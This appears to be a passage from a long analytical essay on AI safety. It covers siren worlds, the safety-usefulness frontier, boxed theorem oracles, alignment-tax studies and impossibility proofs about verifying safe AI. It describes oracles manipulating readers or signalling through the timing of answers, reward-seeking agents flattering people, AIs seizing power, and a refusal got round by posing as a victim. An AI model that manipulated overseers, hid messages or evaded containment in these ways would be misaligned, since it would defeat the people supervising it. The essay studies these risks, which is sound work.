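Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by revising the goal as they go, if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world more slowly than people can react. People can't do this with the laptop, because it goes straight to the final answer.

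### Futures that look good

The programmer could try to avoid proxies by asking people directly. The laptop would simulate a vast number of possible futures, a person would inspect and rate each one, and the laptop would return the one with the highest rating. There could be far too many futures for a real person to inspect, so the programmer would have to simulate an inspector, and might create a mind that suffers.

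The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong called the likely result a "siren world", after the singers in Greek myth who lured sailors to their deaths. The search selects the future that looks best to the inspector, which may not be the best one to live in. If the inspector reads a ten-page description, a future can rank highly if it is pleasant in the ways those pages cover, even if it is dreadful in others. It can rank higher still if the description is very persuasive. Among enough futures, some will have descriptions containing the words and scenes that win over this particular inspector, even if nobody designed them to.

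A longer inspection would help if the search were small. An inspector who asked about prisons as well as schools would reject many bad futures. But an unlimited search also includes futures that are good on every point the inspector checks and terrible on the rest, and futures in which the inspector gets misleading answers. In terms of the earlier calculation, the inspector's error has a very heavy tail, because someone who judges well when nobody is trying to fool them may still be easy to fool in some way that nobody has yet found.

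Armstrong's critics doubted that the hidden parts would be so bad. A society with real freedom, good education and fair wages would probably have little crime, even if nobody asked about crime, and building one with a lot of crime would take extra effort. As with the car, this is a good reason to expect some unstated wishes to come true. It is less reassuring if the future only appears to have freedom and fair wages, since that might take much less effort to build.

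### Wouldn't a clever system know what people meant?

Many people find these failures too stupid to be believable, because they expect a system that can model people in detail to know that nobody wanted a fortress around a camera. One of Armstrong's critics argued that anyone who could build a powerful AI could also explain a word like "liberty", because building the AI is far harder.

The usual reply is that an agent can know what people want without being motivated to do it. With enough computation, the programmer can get a powerful agent by brute force, for example by running a capped AIXI. That agent would learn what people mean by liberty if this helped it predict its rewards. It would use what it learned to get more reward, perhaps by telling people what they wanted to hear. More computation would improve its understanding but would not change its goal.

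The critic then suggested simulating a philosophy student and forbidding the AI to do anything the student considers a violation of liberty. Armstrong's side thought that making the AI obey the student was probably feasible, but that deciding how it may question the student was very hard. If the AI chooses how to describe its plans, an unlimited search will find a description that wins the student's approval even for a bad plan, which is the same problem that an inspector of siren worlds faces.

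In AIXI's formula, the reward is one term, and the other terms handle prediction and planning. A mistake in the reward leaves those other terms intact, so the agent pursues the wrong goal as skilfully as it would have pursued the right one. For this kind of agent, that answers another sceptic, who argued that badly designed software usually just breaks. The sceptic doubted that an AI with a botched goal would be brilliant at pursuing it, since a program meant to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis by accident.

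The sceptic's argument is stronger when applied to systems that learn to follow instructions as people mean them, because their understanding of people helps determine what they do. But developers still have to train such a system on a proxy, such as people's ratings of its answers. It may learn to do what people will rate highly, which differs from what they mean whenever the raters can be fooled.

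## Does making a powerful algorithm safe make it less useful?

An unlimited search finds the best result for its goal, but it also finds the worst flaws in that goal. A programmer who weakens the search to avoid the flaws will usually lose some good results too. The idea that a powerful algorithm can be safe or useful but not both conflates several claims, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

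The safety-usefulness frontier helps to separate them. For each level of safety, it gives the most usefulness that any available design achieves. If a design d has usefulness U(d) and safety S(d), the frontier at safety level s is:

F(s) = the largest U(d) among all designs with S(d) ≥ s

- **The weak claim** is that F never rises as s rises, so the best safe design can't beat the best design overall.
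- **The general claim** is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some unsafe agent achieves more.
- **The strong claim** is that at any acceptable level of safety, F is too low to be worth having.

The weak claim, that a safety requirement can't make the best available algorithm more useful, is true by definition. A stricter standard leaves fewer designs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set can't beat the best of a larger set that contains it. But the requirement may not reduce usefulness either. The fastest program for sorting lists presumably just sorts lists, so banning dangerous sorting programs wouldn't make sorting any slower.

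The strong claim also doesn't follow from the weak one. Suppose the best design overall scores 100 for usefulness, the best safe design scores 95, and the job needs 60. The safe design is less useful, but still good enough. Someone defending the strong claim would have to say how much usefulness the job needs and show that every safe design falls short.

Supporters of the general claim that safety reduces usefulness think somebody could define its terms precisely and show that it holds under fairly weak assumptions. It seems plausible for open-ended goals such as making diamonds or money, since an agent that refuses to steal has fewer ways to get rich. It is less convincing for a task that can be finished, such as sorting a list. An unsafe agent might still seize a power station to reduce its chance of failure by one in a billion. That would technically satisfy the general claim, but the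 gain in reliability would be too small to matter.

One critic of the general claim thought it missed the main difficulty, which is that danger begins at a threshold of capability. Every agent below the threshold is essentially safe, but as capability rises past it, more agents become dangerous and the danger grows. The critic guessed that the threshold is not far above the level of an average human. If so, developers of weak systems can ignore the tradeoff between safety and usefulness, but developers of strong ones may face it suddenly, especially if a system can improve itself or build a more capable successor. The threshold must be lower for lesser harms, since AI models had already broken out of security tests and into real systems by the summer of 2026.

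Theorists disagree about how much room there is between a system too weak to matter and one too strong to control. Some think the gap is very narrow. Others expect it to be wide, because a system that is unsure exactly what people want will avoid extreme outcomes, which are good for only a few goals. It also isn't hard for such a system to learn that people don't want to die. This disagreement matters more than whether safety makes a system any less useful, since the strong claim is plausible only if the gap is narrow.

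### Scissors, rocks and oracles

People usually make the strong claim as an objection to a particular safety measure. Arbital's *Safe but useless* gives a rock as the ideal model of a safe but useless agent, and illustrates the objection with scissors. Safety scissors that are only just sharp enough to cut paper can still cause injury if someone tries hard enough. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe, but then they can't cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that is no defence unless someone can name a very useful reason to cut clay.

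Oracles are the standard test case, because designers can restrict their output as tightly as they like. Free text is the most useful output and the hardest to make safe. Suppose people ask an oracle how to make a better battery and receive a 23-megabyte file of blueprints and factory software. If nobody can check it all, building the factory is much like letting the oracle act for itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that people could also fall for the oracle's manipulation or come to depend on it, but still considers oracles strictly safer than general AI systems.

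Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the next steps as an argument between Alice and Bob. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that this is no safer if the AI answers by writing the code for an agent. Alice suggests sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link to Earth. Bob worries that it could still manipulate whoever reads its answers.

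So Alice limits each answer to a few bits. She also fixes the time of the reply, because the oracle could otherwise send a message by choosing when to answer. People might ask it which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. A one-bit answer is too short to contain blueprints, but it could still recommend the worse policy, and people who needed to ask wouldn't be able to tell.

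Alice's last design outputs only one bit, which a separate program produces. People choose a theorem, and the oracle tries to write a proof from the standard axioms of set theory. A simple checker reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The checker and the proof are then burned. If the checker works, people can trust a 1 whatever the oracle's goals are, but a 0 means very little because the oracle may have found a proof and withheld it.

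Bob agrees that this might work, but calls it useless. He accepts that it would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead. His own field, the theory of AI safety, would gain a month at most, because its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they need. An oracle that suggested theorems would help more, but its suggestions could also steer the design of future AI.

In *Relevant limited AI*, Yudkowsky and alexei turn Bob's complaint into the open problem of finding a task that a limited, much safer AI could do and that would help prevent a catastrophe. The task might have a goal that is unusually easy to state, or need only a well-understood algorithm that doesn't improve itself. Or the AI's options might be so narrow that they include a valuable answer but no dangerous ones. A promise to build only theorem oracles doesn't count, because humanity can't make everyone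 keep it. The strong claim amounts to saying this problem has no solution, which nobody has shown.

A one-bit answer is also more useful than Bob's complaint suggests. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends Alice's design to every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A commenter on Arbital's page added that people can recover a full solution by asking whether any solution starts with 1, using the answer to fix the first bit, and repeating this for each later bit. A solution 1,000 bits long takes about 1,000 questions.

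This again gives the oracle a little influence when a problem has several solutions. If it withholds solutions that start with 1, people get one that starts with 0. That is harmless if any solution will do. But if the solution is a circuit that has to pass certain tests, the oracle can choose which passing circuit people build, so the tests have to exclude every harmful one.

### Is the theorem oracle still useless?

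In Arbital's dialogue, Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had helped produce machine-checked proofs of that hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP. They had also settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results on the equations in full in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the main result, that the flow can "blow up" under an outside force, among formalised theorems.

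The Riemann proof is a good test of whether people can do without trusting the author. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November, and nobody could have read its 17 million lines in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks:

1. The formal statement was correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
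2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proved the right theorem. Two independent tools compared its theorem with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. The proof was valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Lean source code can run commands on the reader's computer, so the independent checkers of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis worked on an inert copy. One of them took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes opening Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, in case the code deleted files.

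Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version would compile, but a statement that is true and still not the intended theorem could pass. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The definitions in another AI-written proof, of the classification of finite simple groups, take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

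Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) objects that people who believe a result because Lean accepted it are still relying on authority. They are, but they're trusting proof checkers rather than the AI that wrote the proof. For a false proof to be accepted, several independent checkers would all have to be wrong in the same way, and two of those used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

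So Alice was right that people can safely learn whether a theorem is true from a system they don't trust. "Useless" also seems too harsh, given how much mathematicians wanted these results. Bob would still object, correctly, that the Riemann hypothesis doesn't prevent a catastrophe. But theorems can also be about software, like the ones about the two checkers. A proof that a hospital's computers have no flaw of a certain kind would protect patients, no matter who or what found it.

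The mathematicians did not test the rest of Alice's design. They published the proofs and hoped to learn new ideas from them, whereas her checker would have destroyed every proof after reading it. Most questions also have no checker like Lean. For example, nobody can run a program to verify an oracle's advice about which policy to adopt.

### A safe tool in the wrong hands

Even a perfect checker protects people only from the oracle, not from whoever asks the questions. A spy could ask whether there is a key starting with 1 that turns an intercepted message into readable text, then find the remaining bits the same way. If the oracle could answer these questions, 256 of them would reveal a 256-bit key, which would take a little over four hours at one question a minute.

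The same argument applies to any sufficiently general tool. If the tool can answer every well-specified question, and some of those questions have harmful answers, anyone who controls the tool can get those answers. This seems hard to dispute for Yitz's laptop, which runs whatever its owner types. To prevent this, a designer has to make the tool less general, make it refuse some requests or control who uses it, and each of these makes the tool less useful to honest users too.

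A few comments on *What could one do with truly unlimited computational power* are about keeping control of the laptop. Yitz would avoid cracking codes at first, for fear that powerful people would notice and take the laptop. He also wouldn't try to build superhuman AI until the world's leading experts on AI ethics had agreed unanimously, unless he thought the laptop was about to fall into the wrong hands. Another reader preferred to start a technology company to keep control, unlike the scientists who built nuclear weapons and soon lost control of them to politicians. Both plans depend entirely on the owner's good intentions, because the laptop would work equally well for anyone who stole it.

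*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers a future AI that surpasses humans at virtually every kind of thinking. Such an AI might take power from humanity if its goals differ from what its designers intended. Successful alignment might replace that catastrophe with another, because the operators of an AI that does what they want could use it to take power themselves.

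They argue that it might not, for several reasons:

- An AI aligned with one company gives no weight to people outside it. An AI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally leaves nobody out.
- Alignment comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough for a would-be dictator to rely on. (The opposite is also possible, and worse.)
- An AI could keep the goals it started with instead of adopting whatever its operators want later. That would make it harder to misuse, though its goals might drift apart from people's as people change.

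Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques make misuse easier in practice, because a method that gives a model good goals can also give it bad ones. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, in which a model is trained on feedback from another model, admitted that the method would make harmful systems easier to train. Without any alignment, an AI would be too unpredictable for anyone to use, including criminals.

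Some other measures avoid the tradeoff. Research on robustness tries to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which gives a criminal little direct help. Outside risk assessments and checks on customers' identities should reduce both kinds of catastrophe. The paper covers only a few alignment techniques, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. The conclusion still seems a good reply to anyone who thinks that solving alignment would answer the misuse argument. An AI could refuse to help with a crime, but few customers want an assistant that resists instructions, so developers have a reason not to build one.

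### How do developers choose?

A frontier shows which combinations of safety and usefulness are possible, but not which one a developer will pick. Buck Shlegeris discusses that choice in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. Suppose having people review everything an AI does would slow a company down by 20%. Someone who wants the company to be safer could persuade it to accept the delay, which Shlegeris calls increasing its safety budget. Or they could invent an automatic monitor that catches the same problems but slows the company by only 5%. That would move the frontier, and the company might adopt the monitor without much persuasion.

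Shlegeris thinks this model works well for a developer who cares about the risks but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. Such a developer will choose the measures that add the most safety for the least delay. Oddly, making this developer more capable can also make it safer, because it can slow down more and still stay ahead. The effect is weaker in practice, since competitors soon learn the same techniques. The model also works when valuable employees threaten to quit unless the company becomes safer, because they know the company well enough to ask for the measures that do the most good for a given burden on it.

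It works badly when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company will then choose whatever satisfies them most cheaply, which may be a visible measure that achieves little rather than an obscure one that achieves a lot. A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid this, because companies would look for the cheapest real reduction in risk. Shlegeris doubts that any government will pass such a law. He expects companies to impose risks of 10% or 20% a year, and a government that believed those figures would do something much more drastic.

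The model also doesn't specify what counts as usefulness. Shlegeris sometimes defines it as the chance that nobody else causes a catastrophe, and safety as the chance that the developer's own AI doesn't cause one. Under this definition, usefulness is close to what Bob wanted from the theorem oracle, and a rock has low usefulness because it does nothing to stop other people's AI.

### Measuring the alignment tax

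Researchers can measure part of the tradeoff in real models by testing a model before and after safety training. They call any loss of ability the alignment tax or safety tax. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the first study of it was in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score before training minus the score after, so it is negative if training raises the score. Most of these studies measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests, which has more to do with misuse than with an agent that seizes its own reward.

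In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a language model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusals. In one version, each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought, and in the other, called SafeChain, it followed long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions that got harmful answers.

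| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain harmed its reasoning much less but also improved its safety less. The reasoning training had itself made the model less safe, more than tripling its share of harmful answers.

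The loss in reasoning ability varied a lot between models. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's science test score by only one percentage point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers. SafeChain's creators had earlier found that their data improved reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues did not see that improvement. They concluded that the tradeoff between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training.

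Later work suggests that "unavoidable" is too strong. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that several methods reduced the tax to a slight loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. It also argues, much as Shlegeris does, that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if they give up little by using it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one reduces the other.

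Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report removing the tax altogether. Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning at the same time. At each step it calculates two gradients, lists of numbers that give the change to the model that would most improve each skill. If the safety gradient g would make reasoning worse, the method removes the part that conflicts with the reasoning gradient r:

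new g = g − (g·r / r·r) × r

Suppose that r is (1, 0) and g is (−3, 4). Then g·r is −3, and the two conflict because this is negative. The formula adds 3 × (1, 0) to g, which gives (0, 4). The model still takes most of the safety step but no longer moves backwards on reasoning. This holds exactly only for very small steps, and if the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, the formula would cancel the whole safety step. To make conflicts rarer, the method also picks the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. In tests on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues found that safety improved, general reasoning did not suffer, and the models refused fewer harmless requests than models trained by other methods.

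## Has a tradeoff between safety and usefulness been proved?

Experiments can show that one safety method reduces usefulness only slightly, but showing that every method must reduce it would take a proof. Nobody has proved this for algorithms in general, though several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove narrower results, and a few claim much more.

The clearest result is about advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) starts from two requests to Claude Opus 5.5. The model refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy, but it did list things a hostile coworker might say when the user asked for them in order to prepare. A bully could get the same list by pretending to be the victim. Could a smarter AI find an answer that helps victims but not bullies?

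### Advice that both sides can read

Mattsson and colleagues study a game in which an AI advises both a defender and an attacker. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. The AI has unlimited computing power, like Yitz's laptop, but the players don't. It can't tell which player is asking, so both get the same advice.

Suppose a guard protects two warehouses, and a thief will raid one of them. The east warehouse holds goods worth 3 and the west holds goods worth 1. The guard can watch only one, and a raid on that one fails. If the guard always watched the east, the thief would always raid the west, so the guard has to choose at random. When the guard watches the east with probability p, raiding the east earns the thief 3(1 − p) on average, and raiding the west earns p. When p is 3/4, the thief earns an average of 3/4 from either raid. Any other p would let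 the thief earn more.

Anyone who knows the guard's best strategy can quickly work out the thief's. The thief has to make both warehouses equally good for the guard to watch, or the guard would watch only the better one. If the thief raids the east with probability q, the guard loses 1 − q on average by watching the east and 3q by watching the west. These are equal when q is 1/4.

Mattsson and colleagues prove a lemma that extends this to nearly all zero-sum games. In a large game, most options are bad, and the hard part is finding which ones to use. An attacker who has the defender's best strategy can see which options the defender uses and which attacking options do best against that strategy. The attacker then only has to solve linear equations to find the right probability for each option. Many processors can share that work, whereas theorists believe that solving the whole game from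 scratch must be done mostly one step at a time.

The main theorem assumes that the attacker can do any calculation the defender can, and can also solve linear equations, but can't do anything harder. In that case, these three conditions can't all hold:

- The advice lets the defender work out the best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the attacker can't work out their own best strategy.
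- Both players get the same advice and can understand it.

The proof is that if the advice lets the defender find the best strategy, an attacker who reads it can find the defender's strategy too, then solve the equations. Any two of the conditions are compatible as long as the attacker can't solve every game alone, because the AI could advise the defender in private, tell everyone everything, or keep quiet.

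One weakness of the theorem is that it is about players with less computing power than an ordinary computer, which can solve quite large zero-sum games. Mattsson and colleagues add a game that is hard for ordinary computers too. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and an attacker with half the guards' total strength attacks one site. The attacker's best odds depend on whether the guards can be divided into two groups of exactly equal strength. Guards with strengths of 3, 5 and 8 can be, but guards with strengths of 3, 6 and 7 can't. With hundreds of guards, finding out whether an equal division exists is one of the hardest problems in NP. But the defender's best strategy uses an equal division whenever there is one, so anyone who sees that strategy learns whether one exists.

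Under the theorem, helping the attacker learn their best strategy also counts as harm, even if the defender loses nothing by it. For example, a guard who watches the east three nights in four loses 3/4 a night on average, however much the thief knows. In a larger game, the advice could stop the attacker from wasting an attack, and it guarantees the attacker a minimum result against any defender. But a defender who follows the advice also has a guarantee, which still holds after the advice is published.

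### Facts instead of calculations

The players may also lack facts that the AI knows. In another of the paper's examples, treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, they get 1/2 each.

With no advice, each player expects 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the attacker still guesses right half the time. The defender gets 1/2 when that happens and 1 otherwise, which averages 3/4. If the AI tells everyone, both players go to the right place and get 1/2 each, so public advice doesn't help the defender here, though private advice would.

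Sometimes the AI can help only the defender by publishing part of what it knows. Suppose there are four equally likely situations, two where the result depends only on what the defender does and two where it depends only on what the attacker does. With no information, each player wins half the time. With full information, the defender wins in the first two situations and the attacker wins in the other two, so each still wins half the time. But suppose the AI identifies the situation only when the defender's choice decides the result. The attacker sees this information too but can't use it, because the attacker's choice doesn't affect those games. The defender wins all of those games and half of the others, or 3/4 overall.

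Claude tried roughly this when Mattsson and colleagues asked it for an answer that would help only a sincere person. It suggested keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager, which seem more useful to a victim than to a bully. Finding the best information to publish can be very hard, even in simple security games, but the laptop could do it for any finite game.

Outside zero-sum games, a well-meaning AI can even make things worse. Suppose a company's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the company with a score of 2. If an AI tries to help by publishing proof whenever the defences are strong, the attacker stays away in those cases and the company scores 3. But when the AI publishes nothing, the attacker concludes that the defences are weak and launches a major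 attack, which leaves the company with −10. The company's average score falls from 2 to −3.5, so it would be better off if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing. In a similar example, private advice lowers the defender's score from 3 to 2, because the attacker expects the defender to be well informed and changes plan.

Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because help and harm are easy to define in them, but they don't think most real conflicts are zero-sum. They also suggest ways for an AI to learn who is asking. Developers already give some new models only to approved customers at first, and an AI could ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would. But an attacker might lie, or behave well for months to earn better advice. The AI could also encrypt its advice with the defender's public key, though this wouldn't work if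 the attacker had the laptop.

The theorem is good evidence of a tradeoff for an adviser that has to treat everyone alike. It doesn't measure how much usefulness such an adviser would lose by holding something back, so it gives little support to the claim that nothing safe can be useful enough.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

Other results are about checking whether a system is safe. No program can read an AI's code and report correctly, in every case, whether the AI will ever do harm. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers every property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes rather than how it is written. No program can decide, for all programs, which of them have such a property.

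*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, explains the proof with an example. Given any program that does no harm itself, one can write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if the original halts. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

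CSER was replying to Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, who argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that nobody can be sure of containing a superintelligent AI. They assumed that such an AI might run any program as part of its work, so checking the AI would mean checking every program. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that they only need to understand the programs they write. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

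*Design implement and verify*, a forum post, used Rice's theorem to argue against after-the-fact safety checks. A reader objected that the same logic would rule out pocket calculators. A program could add two numbers correctly unless some unrelated program halts, in which case its answer is one too low. No general method can tell, for every such program, whether it always adds correctly. But anyone who wants a calculator can write a program that obviously adds correctly.

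The theorem covers only a program's final answers, so it doesn't apply to properties that depend on how the program works. *Rice's theorem*, an explainer on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can find out by running it for five steps. Fox (2024) similarly found, contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral.

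The laptop would remove many of the remaining difficulties. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) considers a neural network that takes an input of fixed size and always stops. A 1,000-bit input has about 10^301 possible values, too many for any physical computer to try. The laptop could try them all and check every output in a minute, but the programmer would still need a second program, which Melo and colleagues call a judge, to decide whether each output is acceptable.

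Without the laptop, a developer could run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless default. This makes the system safe by the judge's standard, but less useful whenever the default replaces something helpful.

An agent is harder to check because its network runs repeatedly and may never stop. The laptop could find out whether a given agent does harm within 10^100 steps in a given simulated world, but it couldn't always find out whether the agent ever will. Melo and colleagues suggest building agents with a counter that forces them to stop, so that a computer could, in principle, answer the question.

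### Can people trust a system that reasons as well as they do?

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. The result depends heavily on how they define them:

- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
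- **Human-level:** the system can solve every problem that a person can provably solve.

The proof adapts the usual one for the halting problem. Suppose people use a system A to find out which programs always halt, and A always gives some answer. Somebody writes a program G that runs forever if A answers that G always halts, and halts otherwise. If A is accurate, it can't answer that G always halts, because G would then run forever. So G halts. Anyone who trusts A can prove this, so they can solve a problem that A can't.

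Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to whether a program ever enters a harmful state. Teaching A the right answer about G doesn't help, because somebody can write a new G for the improved system.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that safety greatly reduces usefulness. People who trust A know only that G stops if A is accurate, and they have assumed that it is. If A could answer in full sentences, it could tell them the same thing by saying "G stops if I am accurate." Nobody needs a program like G outside the proof. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

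They also prove a version with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that A can't judge correctly without running for almost T steps, even though a person can give a short proof that the program won't halt within T steps. With the laptop, A can overcome this limitation by running for longer. The original limitation remains, because the same A would give the same answers on a faster computer.

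### Does a safety certificate survive an update?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether people can certify an AI that rewrites itself. The paper defines a safety property as a set of acceptable behaviours, and self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. Its main theorem about updates covers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and meet a few technical conditions. For any such rule, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the update changes it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe.

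Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can tell whether it will be safe after its next update. If so, only a system that has stopped changing could have a lasting safety certificate.

This doesn't follow from the theorem. A rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe one meets all the conditions, but anyone can predict that it will make a safe program unsafe, though no algorithm can tell which programs were safe to begin with. Under other rules, what will happen to a safe program is undecidable, but the designer can choose a rule that makes only changes that have been proved safe.

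Gumbau Mezquita also disputes Melo and colleagues' proposal to build only systems that halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check any one finite system, though the search may take impractically long. But no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary safety property holds on finite hardware of every possible size. The laptop could check every size up to any limit the programmer chose, which would be enough to cover any hardware people could build.

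### Are safe systems impossibly rare?

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claims. One is that checking whether an AI is safe is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer, which here is a single input that makes the AI act unsafely. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and nobody knows a fast way to solve them.

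Yao's proof turns a logical formula into an AI. Each bit of the AI's input sets one of the formula's variables to true or false, and the AI acts safely exactly when this makes the formula true. The AI is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so checking for perfect safety is hard in the worst case on an ordinary computer. The laptop has unlimited computing power, so it could try every input.

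Yao also argues that checking stays hard if people tolerate a few errors, such as one in a billion. But the proof works only if the tolerated error rate is below 2^(−m), which is one input's share of the total. For one error in a billion, m can be at most 29, which gives about 537 million inputs, and an ordinary computer could try them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion. Yao's reason for caring about the worst case still holds, since random tests could miss a rare input that an attacker, or the AI itself, would look for.

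Yao also claims that safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning that a network picked at random would have no chance of being safe. Yao gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with its parameters, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least some fixed amount. The proof argues that a change to the parameters can always push the margin below that amount. But if a network's margin starts well above it, small changes leave the network safe, so it is surrounded by other safe networks and the safe set has more than zero measure. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim, since about 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies passed its safety test, though that test differed from the one in the proof.

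Even a correct proof of measure zero would reveal little about what designers can build, because they don't choose at random. Whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, but anyone can choose one, such as 7. Engineers often set some of a network's parameters to exactly zero, which would never happen by chance.

Yao also counts behaviours. If an AI gives a yes-or-no answer to every 10-bit input, and only one pattern of answers is safe, then only one in about 10^308 patterns is safe. Only one pattern correctly identifies the prime numbers up to 1,023 too, but a beginner can write a program that produces it.

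Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, goes further and argues that every useful network must fail catastrophically. A universal approximator is a type of network that can closely imitate any continuous function if it is large enough. Yao argues that nearly all functions are full of "catastrophes", so any network that can imitate them must have catastrophes too. But this only shows that some networks of that type have catastrophes, not that all of them do. The word "catastrophe" is also misleading, because Yao uses it for any place where the output changes sharply, such as when a thermostat turns on the heating at 18 degrees.

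The paper's best evidence is that tiny changes to an image or text can make a network give a completely different answer. This weakness is common, but that doesn't prove that every useful system must have it.

### Building the program and the proof together

Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that alignment has no general solution, accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. A designer can take advantage of this by writing a program and its safety proof together. CSER notes that engineers have already done this for an operating system.

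The laptop could search for programs and proofs together, and keep only a program with a valid proof that it meets a safety specification. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the search never has to decide whether the rejected programs are safe. It would miss safe programs whose safety has no proof, or only a very long one. That matters only if all the useful safe programs are among them, and none of these theorems shows that they all are.

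*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that even a valid proof about how an AI will behave in the real world may fail because people are wrong about how the world works. More computation wouldn't correct those mistakes.

Proofs may matter most for systems that keep changing. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares two kinds of gate that decide which changes an AI may make to itself. A classifier accepts changes that look safe according to some measurements, while a verifier accepts only changes it can prove are safe. Scrivens asks whether either gate could allow endless improvement while keeping the total risk finite.

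Let δ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and t the chance that it accepts a safe one. If safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements, a classifier must obey

t ≤ C × δ^β

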